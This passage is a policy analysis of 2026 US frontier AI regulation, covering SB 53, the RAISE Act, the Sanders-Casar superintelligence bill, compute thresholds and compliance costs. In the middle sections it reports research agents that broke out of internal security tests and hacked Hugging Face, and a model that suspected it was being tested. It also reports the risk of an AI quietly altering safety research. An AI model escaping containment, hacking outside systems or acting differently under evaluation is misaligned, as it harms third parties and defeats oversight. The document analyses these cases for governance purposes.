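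- Exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Here Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.
- Vulnerability discovery, which means finding the flaw in the first place. Here the gain is unclear.

Serious software flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that several AI scanners had already checked. Epoch AI still thinks the concern is more than hype, because wide access to such a model would force everyone to fix flaws much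 faster.

For the first premise, this means that the direction of progress was predictable but the timing was off by some months, which is a weaker claim than "nobody can know what a model will do". The timing error still matters to a regulator, because most agencies need more than seven months to write a rule. Anthropic's later models are stronger, so the figures for Mythos Preview describe what was surprising in April 2026 and understate what models can do now.

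### Accidents before release

The third premise rested on hypothetical cases until the break-out at OpenAI in July 2026 provided a real one. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it happened during internal security tests, and that the models compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. A research model that nobody outside the company could use was mainly responsible, and it was running with reduced safeguards.

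*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that OpenAI called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to support a joint investigation. In a later update, OpenAI (2026) said it had never planned to release the prototype and had since deactivated it, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. It also brought in the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved. Anthropic's three cases, which MeriTalk lists beside OpenAI's, also began in test environments, although outside evaluators ran those environments.

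A rule that begins at release would not have covered the OpenAI model. Breaking into a computer is already a crime, and *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes the incidents as violations of the law. But the main US computer-crime statute punishes people who access a computer intentionally, and OpenAI describes its models as acting against the goals of the tests, so a negligence claim fits better. General law works tolerably well here after the fact, because Hugging Face knows whom to sue and OpenAI can afford to pay, but it contains no specific duty to isolate a dangerous model before testing it.

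The incidents therefore strongly support the third premise but do not change the case for the second or fifth. Nobody has reported harm that was irreversible or too large for a developer to pay for.

They also complicate the fourth. The public did learn a great deal, but mostly from OpenAI and the groups working with it. The main technical report came out five weeks after the first disclosure. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* that the report left some matters undisclosed. But according to the senators' office, OpenAI itself needed nearly two weeks to discover the breach. A duty to report cannot produce information the company lacks, so if developers sometimes don't know what their models are doing, a rule has to require monitoring as well as disclosure.

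Ordinary internal use raises the same problem, even without a break-out. An early version of Mythos Preview went into use inside Anthropic on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, hugobowne's notes on the company's technical documentation. Anthropic had added a 24-hour round of safety tests before its staff could use the model as an agent. hugobowne's *Section 4a* records that these tests did not catch the most concerning behaviours. In a risk report on the model, Anthropic says that an AI with broad internal access could tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. No outsider would see such a change, and the harm might appear only in a later model.

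### Models that suspect a test

Under most proposals for frontier rules, a developer or an agency tests a model for dangerous behaviour, and the result determines what happens next. This works only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.

The blog monkfrom.earth, drawing on Anthropic's documentation, reports evidence that in about 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. This does not show that the model behaved better as a result. But Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the tests and reduced emissions during them. Regulators would like to avoid a similar problem with AI, where a model could behave differently in tests even if no engineer programmed it to.

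This evidence strengthens the fourth premise, and so the case for frontier rules, because the people best placed to interpret a doubtful test result are those with access to the model's internal workings, and they mostly work for the developer. But it also weakens the case for any law that treats a passed test as proof of safety. A regulator could respond by asking for several kinds of evidence, including records of how the model behaved in ordinary internal use, and by giving outside evaluators deeper access.

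### The superintelligence statement and the Sanders-Casar bill

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The statement does not say who would judge whether a consensus exists.

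Before his and Casar's bill, Sanders had drawn on the statement in a bill he introduced in March 2026 to stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed safety legislation (U.S. Congress, 2026). *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, a forum post, notes that this earlier bill opens by citing the statement and a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause.

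The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act followed in September. It combines two measures. The first is a permanent ban on superintelligence, whereas the statement's prohibition has conditions for ending it. The second is a temporary pause on "advanced" AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would cover systems whose training took 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of the Hawley-Blumenthal threshold. It would begin at once and end when the new department had its full staff and clear rules. Any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter, a form of license, from the department.

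According to the sponsors' release of 23 September, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that break the law would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) adds that certain people who recklessly violate the law would face prison terms, and that the department could order a dangerous system off the internet.

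The sponsors justify this partly by pointing to promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their models outran their safeguards. The office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes these promises and complains that none of the companies has acted on them. The politics are unfavourable to the bill. The day before its introduction, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The bill has stayed in committee.

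### Whether the risks are speculative

Critics object that frontier rules would impose real costs to prevent imagined disasters. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes an early sceptic who found the claims about Mythos overhyped, partly because outsiders could not examine the model. Marcus doubts that Mythos is anything like AGI, but he replies that AI does not need to be AGI to cause harm.

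The sceptics' case on hacking is now much weaker. A government institute did examine the model, and the July accidents had real victims. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by scientists from many countries, treated AI cyberattacks as largely hypothetical in 2025 but described real ones in its 2026 edition.

The step from hacking to the disempowerment of humanity is much larger, and nothing that happened in 2026 went that far. Some people who build these systems still take the possibility seriously. The Los Angeles Times quotes one of the bill's supporters, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity, who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of current development. People in his position have inside knowledge and take some professional risk by speaking, but their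 warnings are forecasts, and other insiders make different ones.

Bommasani and colleagues reply more generally that evidence includes simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries, as well as harm already observed. This must be right for irreversible harms, because a government that waits to observe one will act too late to prevent it. But the same reasoning could justify guarding against almost any disaster that someone can describe, so the likelihood still has to matter. How likely the disaster must be depends largely on how burdensome the rule is. A government can require a company to report that its model broke into another firm's systems without believing in catastrophe, but it needs to be fairly confident of one to justify a permanent ban. Narayanan and Kapoor, who treat AI as a normal technology, accept several measures like the reporting requirement and would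 reject a permanent ban.

### Whether a law can define "exceeding human ability"

The texts themselves show why this objection has force. Each draws the line in a different place.

| Text | Compared with people | Range of tasks | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Significantly outperforms all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | None |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Matches or exceeds | Most domains or tasks | Must also work autonomously for long periods **and** potentially be able to alter itself in ways that could evade human control |
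| Sanders-Casar summary, 3 September 2026 | Matches or exceeds | A broad range | **Or** is able to disempower humanity |
| Sanders-Casar release, 23 September 2026 | Exceeds | Most domains | **Or** is able to destroy or disempower humanity |

The sponsors narrowed their definition within three weeks, from systems that match or exceed people to systems that exceed them. The later wording still doesn't specify which people "human cognitive performance" refers to. Models that millions of people use could plausibly exceed the performance of an average adult in most written tasks, but perhaps none exceeds that of the best expert in each field. These two standards are years of progress apart, and which one applies could decide whether a company's directors face prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

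Defenders can reply that law often relies on standards that nobody can measure exactly, such as "reasonable care", and leaves agencies and courts to work out the details. That is a fair answer for civil duties but a weaker one for criminal duties. A department could reduce the problem by publishing a list of tests and letting companies ask for a ruling before they proceed.

How precise a definition must be also depends on what it is used for. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have the Energy Department study and plan for superintelligence, but the duty to submit to testing depends on the 10^26 threshold, which a developer can calculate. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by law. A vague definition of superintelligence therefore does little damage in that bill,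 though it would do a great deal in a ban. The objection defeats some drafts of a ban but does not weaken the case for frontier rules in general.

### Whether anyone could verify a ban

A ban that only honest companies obey might be worse than no ban, so someone has to be able to tell whether a developer is building a forbidden system.

A ban that depends on ability is hard to enforce in time, because an inspector can establish that a system exceeds human performance only by testing it after it has been built. The sponsors seem to have foreseen this, since they give their department the job of supervising a superintelligence's destruction. The tests might also mislead inspectors if the system recognised them. The pause would therefore prevent more than the ban, because it depends on computing power instead.

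Supporters of verification usually start with hardware, because training a frontier model takes large data centres that are hard to hide. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department propose automated, continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. Sanders's March bill would go further, with quarterly public reports on every AI data centre and powers to inspect and demand records, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. Verification within one country looks achievable, at least for the largest training runs. The government can already stop a model it knows about, as it did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two in June 2026.

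Supporters of hardware monitoring acknowledge that it becomes less effective as methods improve, because developers then need less computing power for the same ability. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require the department to plan for this. A threshold that catches every dangerous model today will miss some in a few years unless someone keeps lowering it, and each reduction brings more companies and data centres under inspection. A record of chips in use also doesn't show what they are computing. A data centre that serves customers by day could train a model at night, so inspectors would need access to the developer's logs as well as its buildings.

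To deal with other countries, Sanders and Casar rely on international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. None of these yet gives an American inspector access to a foreign data centre. A government could adopt reporting and testing duties for its own developers without solving the problem of foreign inspections, because those duties make the country's laboratories safer whatever other countries do. But a permanent ban on superintelligence achieves its purpose only if every country able to build it also refrains from doing so.

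## Choosing whom the rule binds, what it demands and what it costs

A government that wants to regulate frontier AI without banning it has to decide whom or what the rules apply to. They can apply to the organisations that use a model, to the model as a product, or to the company that builds it. That choice determines how many organisations need compliance staff and whether the rules cover a system that no customer ever uses.

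### Use, model or developer

A use-based rule applies when someone uses AI for a particular purpose, as New York City's audit rule for hiring tools does. Supporters argue that duties should depend on the purpose because the same model is harmless when a restaurant uses it to write menus and risky when a clinic uses it to set drug doses. Developers stay free to experiment, and the regulators that already supervise clinics and banks can enforce the rule.

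A model-based rule applies to any model with certain properties, whatever people do with it. The developer tests the model once, so thousands of customers don't each have to try to. SB 1047, a model-based bill vetoed in California, would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to have safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage.

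A developer-based rule applies to a company because of its size or spending. It can cover how the company vets staff, isolates its tests and uses its own models, as well as what it sells.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, favour developer-based rules for frontier AI. They think use-based rules are heavier than they look, and cite a Texas bill, HB 1709, as an example. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI made a decision with a material effect on someone's access to jobs, loans or services. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that a business might have needed an assessment for advertising a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the advert. Drafting the job description with a chatbot might also have required one.

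Use-based rules also miss some risks. If a model learns during training to deceive people, a clinic that buys it is unlikely to notice. A rule for users would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

Use-based rules can still be right for hiring or lending. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal excludes narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims, and a country could sensibly have both kinds of rule.

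### The case for binding large developers

Their argument begins with dangers that are not properties of any single model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. If a company has a very capable agent that lacks knowledge of how to make pathogens, and a much weaker model that has it, an inspector who examines each model separately might pass both.

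Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with how the United States regulates drugs and banks. Drug law applies to each product, which makes sense because what a company does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes the pill riskier. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal processes fail, so much of financial regulation applies to the institution. They think AI developers are more like banks, since a developer keeps changing, monitoring and defending its models after release.

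Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than one based on models, because the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the technology. They counted five to ten such firms in the United States in 2025. A high threshold also exempts start-ups and lets a small agency focus its few experts on the companies that matter most.

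A developer-based law is also easier to draft. If a law requires a report on each "new model", its drafters must define when an old model with extra training becomes a new one. A developer-based law can avoid this by requiring the company to report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found, and to give notice of big decisions in between.

Their most persuasive point is that the law's main purpose at this stage is to help the public and government find out how serious the risks are. A law that applied only to models already known to be dangerous would assume the risks were already understood, and would give developers a reason not to investigate them.

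The proposal specifies whom the rule would bind but not what it would require of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they may disagree about the requirements, and the options they list range from disclosure to oversight as intensive as a nuclear plant's. Such a law would bind OpenAI, which Ball has since joined, according to the contributor list of *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's law.

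They have a good answer to the objection that a developer could escape the rule by splitting itself into several companies, each spending less than $1 billion. Banking and labour law already have tests for treating companies under common control as one, and with so few firms at the frontier, an attempt would be easy to spot.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have more trouble with the possibility that dangerous abilities spread. If a model well behind the frontier could help someone build a biological weapon, a rule for the biggest spenders would miss most of the danger. They admit they have no very good answer. They suggest heavy investment in resilience and maintain that the frontier would still need its own rules.

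Their sample wording also shares the vagueness of the superintelligence bills, because it defines the relevant research partly by whether it aims at reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". The vagueness matters less here, since nobody would seriously dispute that OpenAI or Google qualifies, but a carmaker spending $1 billion on self-driving software might need a lawyer to tell it whether it qualifies.

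They also describe a compromise in which a model's training compute triggers duties that cover the whole company. California enacted a roughly similar law nearly three months after their paper appeared.

### How thresholds sort three companies

Compute thresholds are popular because a developer can calculate how much compute a model will use before training starts. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock and colleagues, 2024) describes a weakness in this approach, which is that it uses compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. Each additional proxy makes it easier for a definition to drift from its purpose.

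The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users, and it can change the threshold.

California's SB 53 bases a company's duties on its training compute and revenue, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). A company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model is a "frontier developer" and has some basic duties. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties.

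Three invented companies show how much the choice matters.

- **Alder** trained its model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It has $10 billion in revenue and spends $8 billion a year on AI research. Its model can complete a simulated attack on a company network.
- **Birch** is a start-up that used 2 × 10^26 operations. It has $20 million in revenue but spends $1.5 billion of its investors' money on research. Its model is good at mathematics and poor at hacking.
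- **Cedar** used only 6 × 10^24 operations, because it trained its model on the outputs of a larger one. It earns $600 million, mostly from accounting software, and spends $100 million on AI research. Its model can complete the attack.

| Test | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: more than 10^25 operations | Covered | Covered | Only if the Commission designates it |
| SB 53, basic duties: more than 10^26 operations | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
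| SB 53, full duties: also more than $500 million in revenue | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Revenue above $500 million, with no compute test | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| More than $1 billion a year on general AI research | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Capability: the model can complete the simulated attack | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

The capability test gives the right answer if the worry is network attacks. The revenue test gives the same answer only by luck, since Cedar's accounting customers have nothing to do with what its model can do. But a capability test has practical problems. Nobody knows the result until the model exists, experts disagree about how to measure many dangerous abilities, and a company that doesn't want to be covered can avoid running the test.

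Legislators can combine tests, and a rule covers more models if they join the tests with "or" rather than "and". Bullock and colleagues trace this through drafts of SB 1047. In May 2024 the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* models likely to perform as well as those did in 2024. The second test would have caught efficient models like Cedar's. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped that test, and the final version covered models above 10^26 operations *and* above $100 million in training cost. The cost threshold kept the bill from covering more companies as computing became cheaper, but the bill no longer covered models like Cedar's.

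### Where compute thresholds fail

A model can gain capability from training done after the main run. A developer first trains it on a huge body of text, then improves it by other methods, such as rewarding it for correct answers. Suppose the first stage takes 9 × 10^25 operations and the second takes 2 × 10^25. SB 53 counts both stages, so the total of 1.1 × 10^26 puts the model above the law's threshold of 10^26. The model would fall below that threshold if only the first stage counted.

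Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a count of all the computing used should include failed runs, or the computing that produced artificial training data. A company near the threshold has good reason to prefer the answer that exempts it, and two states with identically worded laws could answer differently.

Run-time computation is a bigger problem because a training threshold doesn't count it at all. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that does better on many tasks when it has longer to work on them. Developers can also run many copies of a model at once without changing its training compute. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to California's complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

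Cedar got its model by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. This can transfer much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computing. SB 53 counts the operations a developer applies to an existing model, but it doesn't clearly count those someone else used to train a separate model whose answers the developer collected. A related gap could open as AI does more of the research. A developer might use a model above the computing threshold to find a more efficient design, then train a stronger successor below the threshold.

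Thresholds can also cover too many companies. As computing gets cheaper, companies far behind the frontier will be able to afford 10^26 operations. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that otherwise likes the law's limited scope, doubts whether the department will persuade the legislature.

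A compute threshold still works tolerably as a first filter, as long as someone can add or remove companies that it misclassifies. The European Commission has that power, but California's agencies do not.

### What each duty can detect or stop

After deciding which companies a law covers, lawmakers must decide what those companies have to do. The possible duties range from light ones, such as publishing a document, to strict ones, such as asking permission. Most American lawmakers have chosen lighter duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most ambitious state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law.

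A rule can require a company to **publish a safety plan** describing how it looks for dangerous abilities and what it does if it finds them. If the law also makes the company follow its plan, as SB 53 does, a voluntary promise becomes enforceable. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But outsiders can detect a breach only if they can see what the company actually did. The requirement also gives the company a reason to promise little or to be vague.

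**Reporting incidents.** After an accident, a report can help other laboratories avoid the next one. But a company can only report an accident it has noticed, and a deadline that runs from discovery doesn't start until then. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the Hugging Face breach. Reporting also depends on how the law defines an incident, which mattered a great deal in California.

**Outside auditors** with access to logs and staff can check whether the company does what its plan describes. In the OpenAI case, a competent auditor might have asked how well the test environment was isolated. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, as banks once paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and an annual visit can miss a risky experiment that lasts a week. In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first American law requiring third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's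 *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

**Testing before release** means that a government body or an approved laboratory examines the model before customers get it. This can find a dangerous ability in time to act, but it stops a release only if the tester can order a delay. It doesn't cover a model that the company uses only internally, unless the duty to test begins before internal use. Testing is also less reliable if the model recognises that it is being tested.

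**Licensing.** A licence is the only one of these duties that stops a company by default, because the company cannot proceed until the government agrees. A licence required only at release would not have prevented the July break-out, but one required for training might have, if the agency had asked the right questions about containment. Officials would find that hard because they know less about the system than its builders do. The agency can also err by holding up a safe and useful model for months.

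The higher duties depend on the lower ones. An auditor needs a plan to check against, and an agency without incident reports has little basis for refusing a licence. So a government unsure how large the risk is loses little by starting with plans and reports, as long as it defines them well enough to learn from them.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts about each new model when releasing it, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety plan, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

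The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

An earlier draft of the bill was stricter. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection first added a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening small start-ups. By the time of the committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), legislators had raised the threshold to $500 million and dropped a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030.

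New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the original covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train. The final version uses California's test instead, and it now shares most of its wording with California's law. The differences below come from the amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

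| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or reasonably believing, that one occurred |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration and fees | None | Large developers must file a statement every two years and share the office's costs |
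| Power to add reporting duties | Needs a new law | The office can write rules |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Takes effect | Already in force | 1 January 2027 |

In New York, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current registration statement on file. This requirement is a little like a licence, but the office does not approve or refuse models, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed.

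Both laws impose civil penalties only on large developers, which leaves an odd gap. California requires Birch, with its $20 million in revenue, to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but SB 53 provides no fine if it doesn't.

### Enforcement so far

The RAISE Act is not yet in force, so the only evidence so far comes from California's SB 53, and there is little of it. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the California law. The group argued that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the special safeguards that its published plan called for on models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the plan, although it also called the plan's wording "ambiguous". No penalty appears to have followed.

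The episode fits a criticism from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The break-out in July was a harder test of the law, which did not cover it, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is probably because of the law's definitions. Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident require a death or an injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents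 breaking into another company fall outside all four if nobody is hurt and the damage stays well below $1 billion.

This is a failure of drafting more than of incident reporting, and OpenAI itself has asked for changes. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security. Singer and colleagues also want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

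On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under general law. According to IBTimes UK, he brought one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law and another for public nuisance, a centuries-old doctrine about conduct that harms a whole community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

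This is good evidence for people who doubt the need for AI-specific rules, because the most serious action yet over the break-out relies on law that would exist without SB 53. But the suit also shows the limits of that law. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 episodes once against both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. An order to change its practices or give up profits would matter much more. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office also complains that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, so the office doesn't know the full extent of the problem. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records that the office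 had already needed a subpoena to pursue those questions. A routine duty to report such events would have given the state some of the answers earlier.

### Insurance, certification and an industry regulator

Some people accept that frontier developers need outside checks but don't want a government agency to do the checking.

Insurance would put a price on risk, so a developer with better containment would pay a lower premium. Car insurers can price risk because they have records of millions of crashes. Nobody has comparable records for frontier AI, so early premiums would be close to guesses. Compulsory incident reports would help by giving insurers data.

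Under private certification, an approved body would check whether a developer meets a standard. Companies would need a reason to take part, such as protection from some lawsuits. Ball and Ramakrishnan point readers to separate papers in which they take different views on whether frontier regulation should displace ordinary liability or make use of it. Protection from lawsuits would be valuable to developers, so if several certifiers compete and each developer picks its own, the most lenient may win the business. An injured person could then lose the right to sue because of a weak certificate.

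The third model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by its members. Brokerages that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules. An AI version could pay enough to attract engineers and could revise a testing standard in weeks, while a legislature might take a year.

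The comparison is weaker than it looks, because FINRA has thousands of members and a frontier AI body might have eight. Each of the eight would supply a large part of the budget and know which rule was aimed at it. The threat of expulsion might not be credible, because expelling a frontier developer would be a national event, while expelling a brokerage barely affects the market. If a company had to belong to the body to operate, membership would be a licence granted partly by its competitors. A government supervisor with power to overrule the body would reduce these problems, but it would also create the agency the model was supposed to avoid.

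The legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws have already proposed a looser version. KTVU reports that in September 2026 Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech asked the leading companies to negotiate a joint framework for the pace of development, with independent verification. They presented it as a stopgap because technology was moving faster than government, and said it should not replace legislation.

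### What compliance costs

The debate over cost has mostly lacked figures. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, an opinion post written after several developers endorsed federal rules, repeats the complaint that such rules favour large laboratories, but doesn't estimate the cost of audits or duties of care. The CCIA's $600 billion estimate covers the gains from overriding state AI laws, not the cost of a safety plan or an incident report.

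Suppose compliance costs a developer $5 million a year, enough to employ 15 specialists at $250,000 each and pay outside auditors $1.25 million.

| Annual revenue | $5 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% |
| $500 million | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% |

If all three companies had to comply, the smallest would spend 25% of its revenue on compliance, 500 times the largest company's share, which could put it out of business. The claim that rules entrench large firms is therefore right when every company must pay the same fixed cost.

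SB 53's main duties, by contrast, apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so the $20 million company owes no safety plan or quarterly summary. For the companies that must comply in full, the cost in this example is at most 1% of revenue, which gives their exempt rivals a small advantage. That maximum would have been 5% if the revenue line had not been raised from $100 million.

The same arithmetic can set a rough revenue threshold by dividing the expected annual cost by the largest share of revenue that seems acceptable. A cost of $5 million and a share of 1% give a threshold of $500 million. If outside audits and government testing raised the cost to $50 million, the threshold would have to rise to $5 billion to keep the share at 1%. A threshold that suits a publication duty may therefore be far too low for a stricter one, and a legislature that adds duties later should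 reconsider it.

Revenue can be a poor measure of what a company can afford, however. Birch earns $20 million but spends $1.5 billion a year, so $5 million is a quarter of its revenue but only a third of 1% of its spending. It could easily afford a safety plan, yet the revenue test exempts it while it trains a model above 10^26 operations. A test based on research spending would suit Birch better. More generally, a rule should measure a company's size by whatever pays for the compliance work, which for a young AI company is usually its investors' money.

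A threshold also creates a jump in costs. A company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million owes the whole $5 million. At a 10% profit margin, that is about a tenth of its profit, which is unwelcome but hardly a reason to stop growing. Phasing in the duties over two or three years would make the increase more gradual.

Delay can cost more than paperwork. If a licence holds up a new model for three months, and the model would have earned $100 million a year, the company loses $25 million in sales, five times its annual compliance bill. A large developer can keep selling its older models while it waits, but a start-up with one product may run out of money. The entrenchment argument is therefore much stronger against licensing than against publication or incident reports. A size threshold only partly answers it, because a licence meant to stop dangerous models cannot easily exempt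 a small company that builds one.

Companies may break even an inexpensive rule if the fine is less than the cost of complying. If following SB 53 costs $5 million a year and the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, a company that cared only about money might prefer to risk the fine. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, that fine is 0.01% of a year's sales. Companies also have other reasons to comply, because they could damage their reputation, lose customers or be fined for several violations at once. But for the fine itself to deter them, a legislature would have to tie it to revenue or to the cost of the skipped duty.

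## Choosing between one national rule and separate state rules

The $5 million compliance cost in the last example was for a single law. A developer that sells one model across the United States could face several, and the cost of each additional law depends on how much it overlaps with the others. Suppose ten states each pass a law that would cost $5 million a year to follow on its own. If the laws have nothing in common, the developer pays $50 million a year. If nine-tenths of the work for one law also satisfies the others, it pays $5 million for the first and $500,000 for each of the other nine, or $9.5 million a year in all.

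### The patchwork argument and the reply

Supporters of a single national rule fear something close to the first case. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) counts 1,134 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025 and 131 that became law, using data last updated that July. It describes three ways differing state laws slow AI down. Vendors spend time on state-specific features and contract terms instead of improving their products. Each state becomes a separate, smaller market that is less profitable to serve. And one state's liability rule can keep a product out of other states too, if insurers refuse to cover the risk.

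The number of laws is a poor measure of these costs, because laws that differ don't necessarily conflict. A developer that reports an incident to both California and New York within 72 hours, for example, meets both states' deadlines. Laws conflict when obeying one makes it hard to obey another. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, gave an example at a panel on 1 December 2026, saying that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He added that small businesses suffer most from inconsistent rules and may withdraw from some states.

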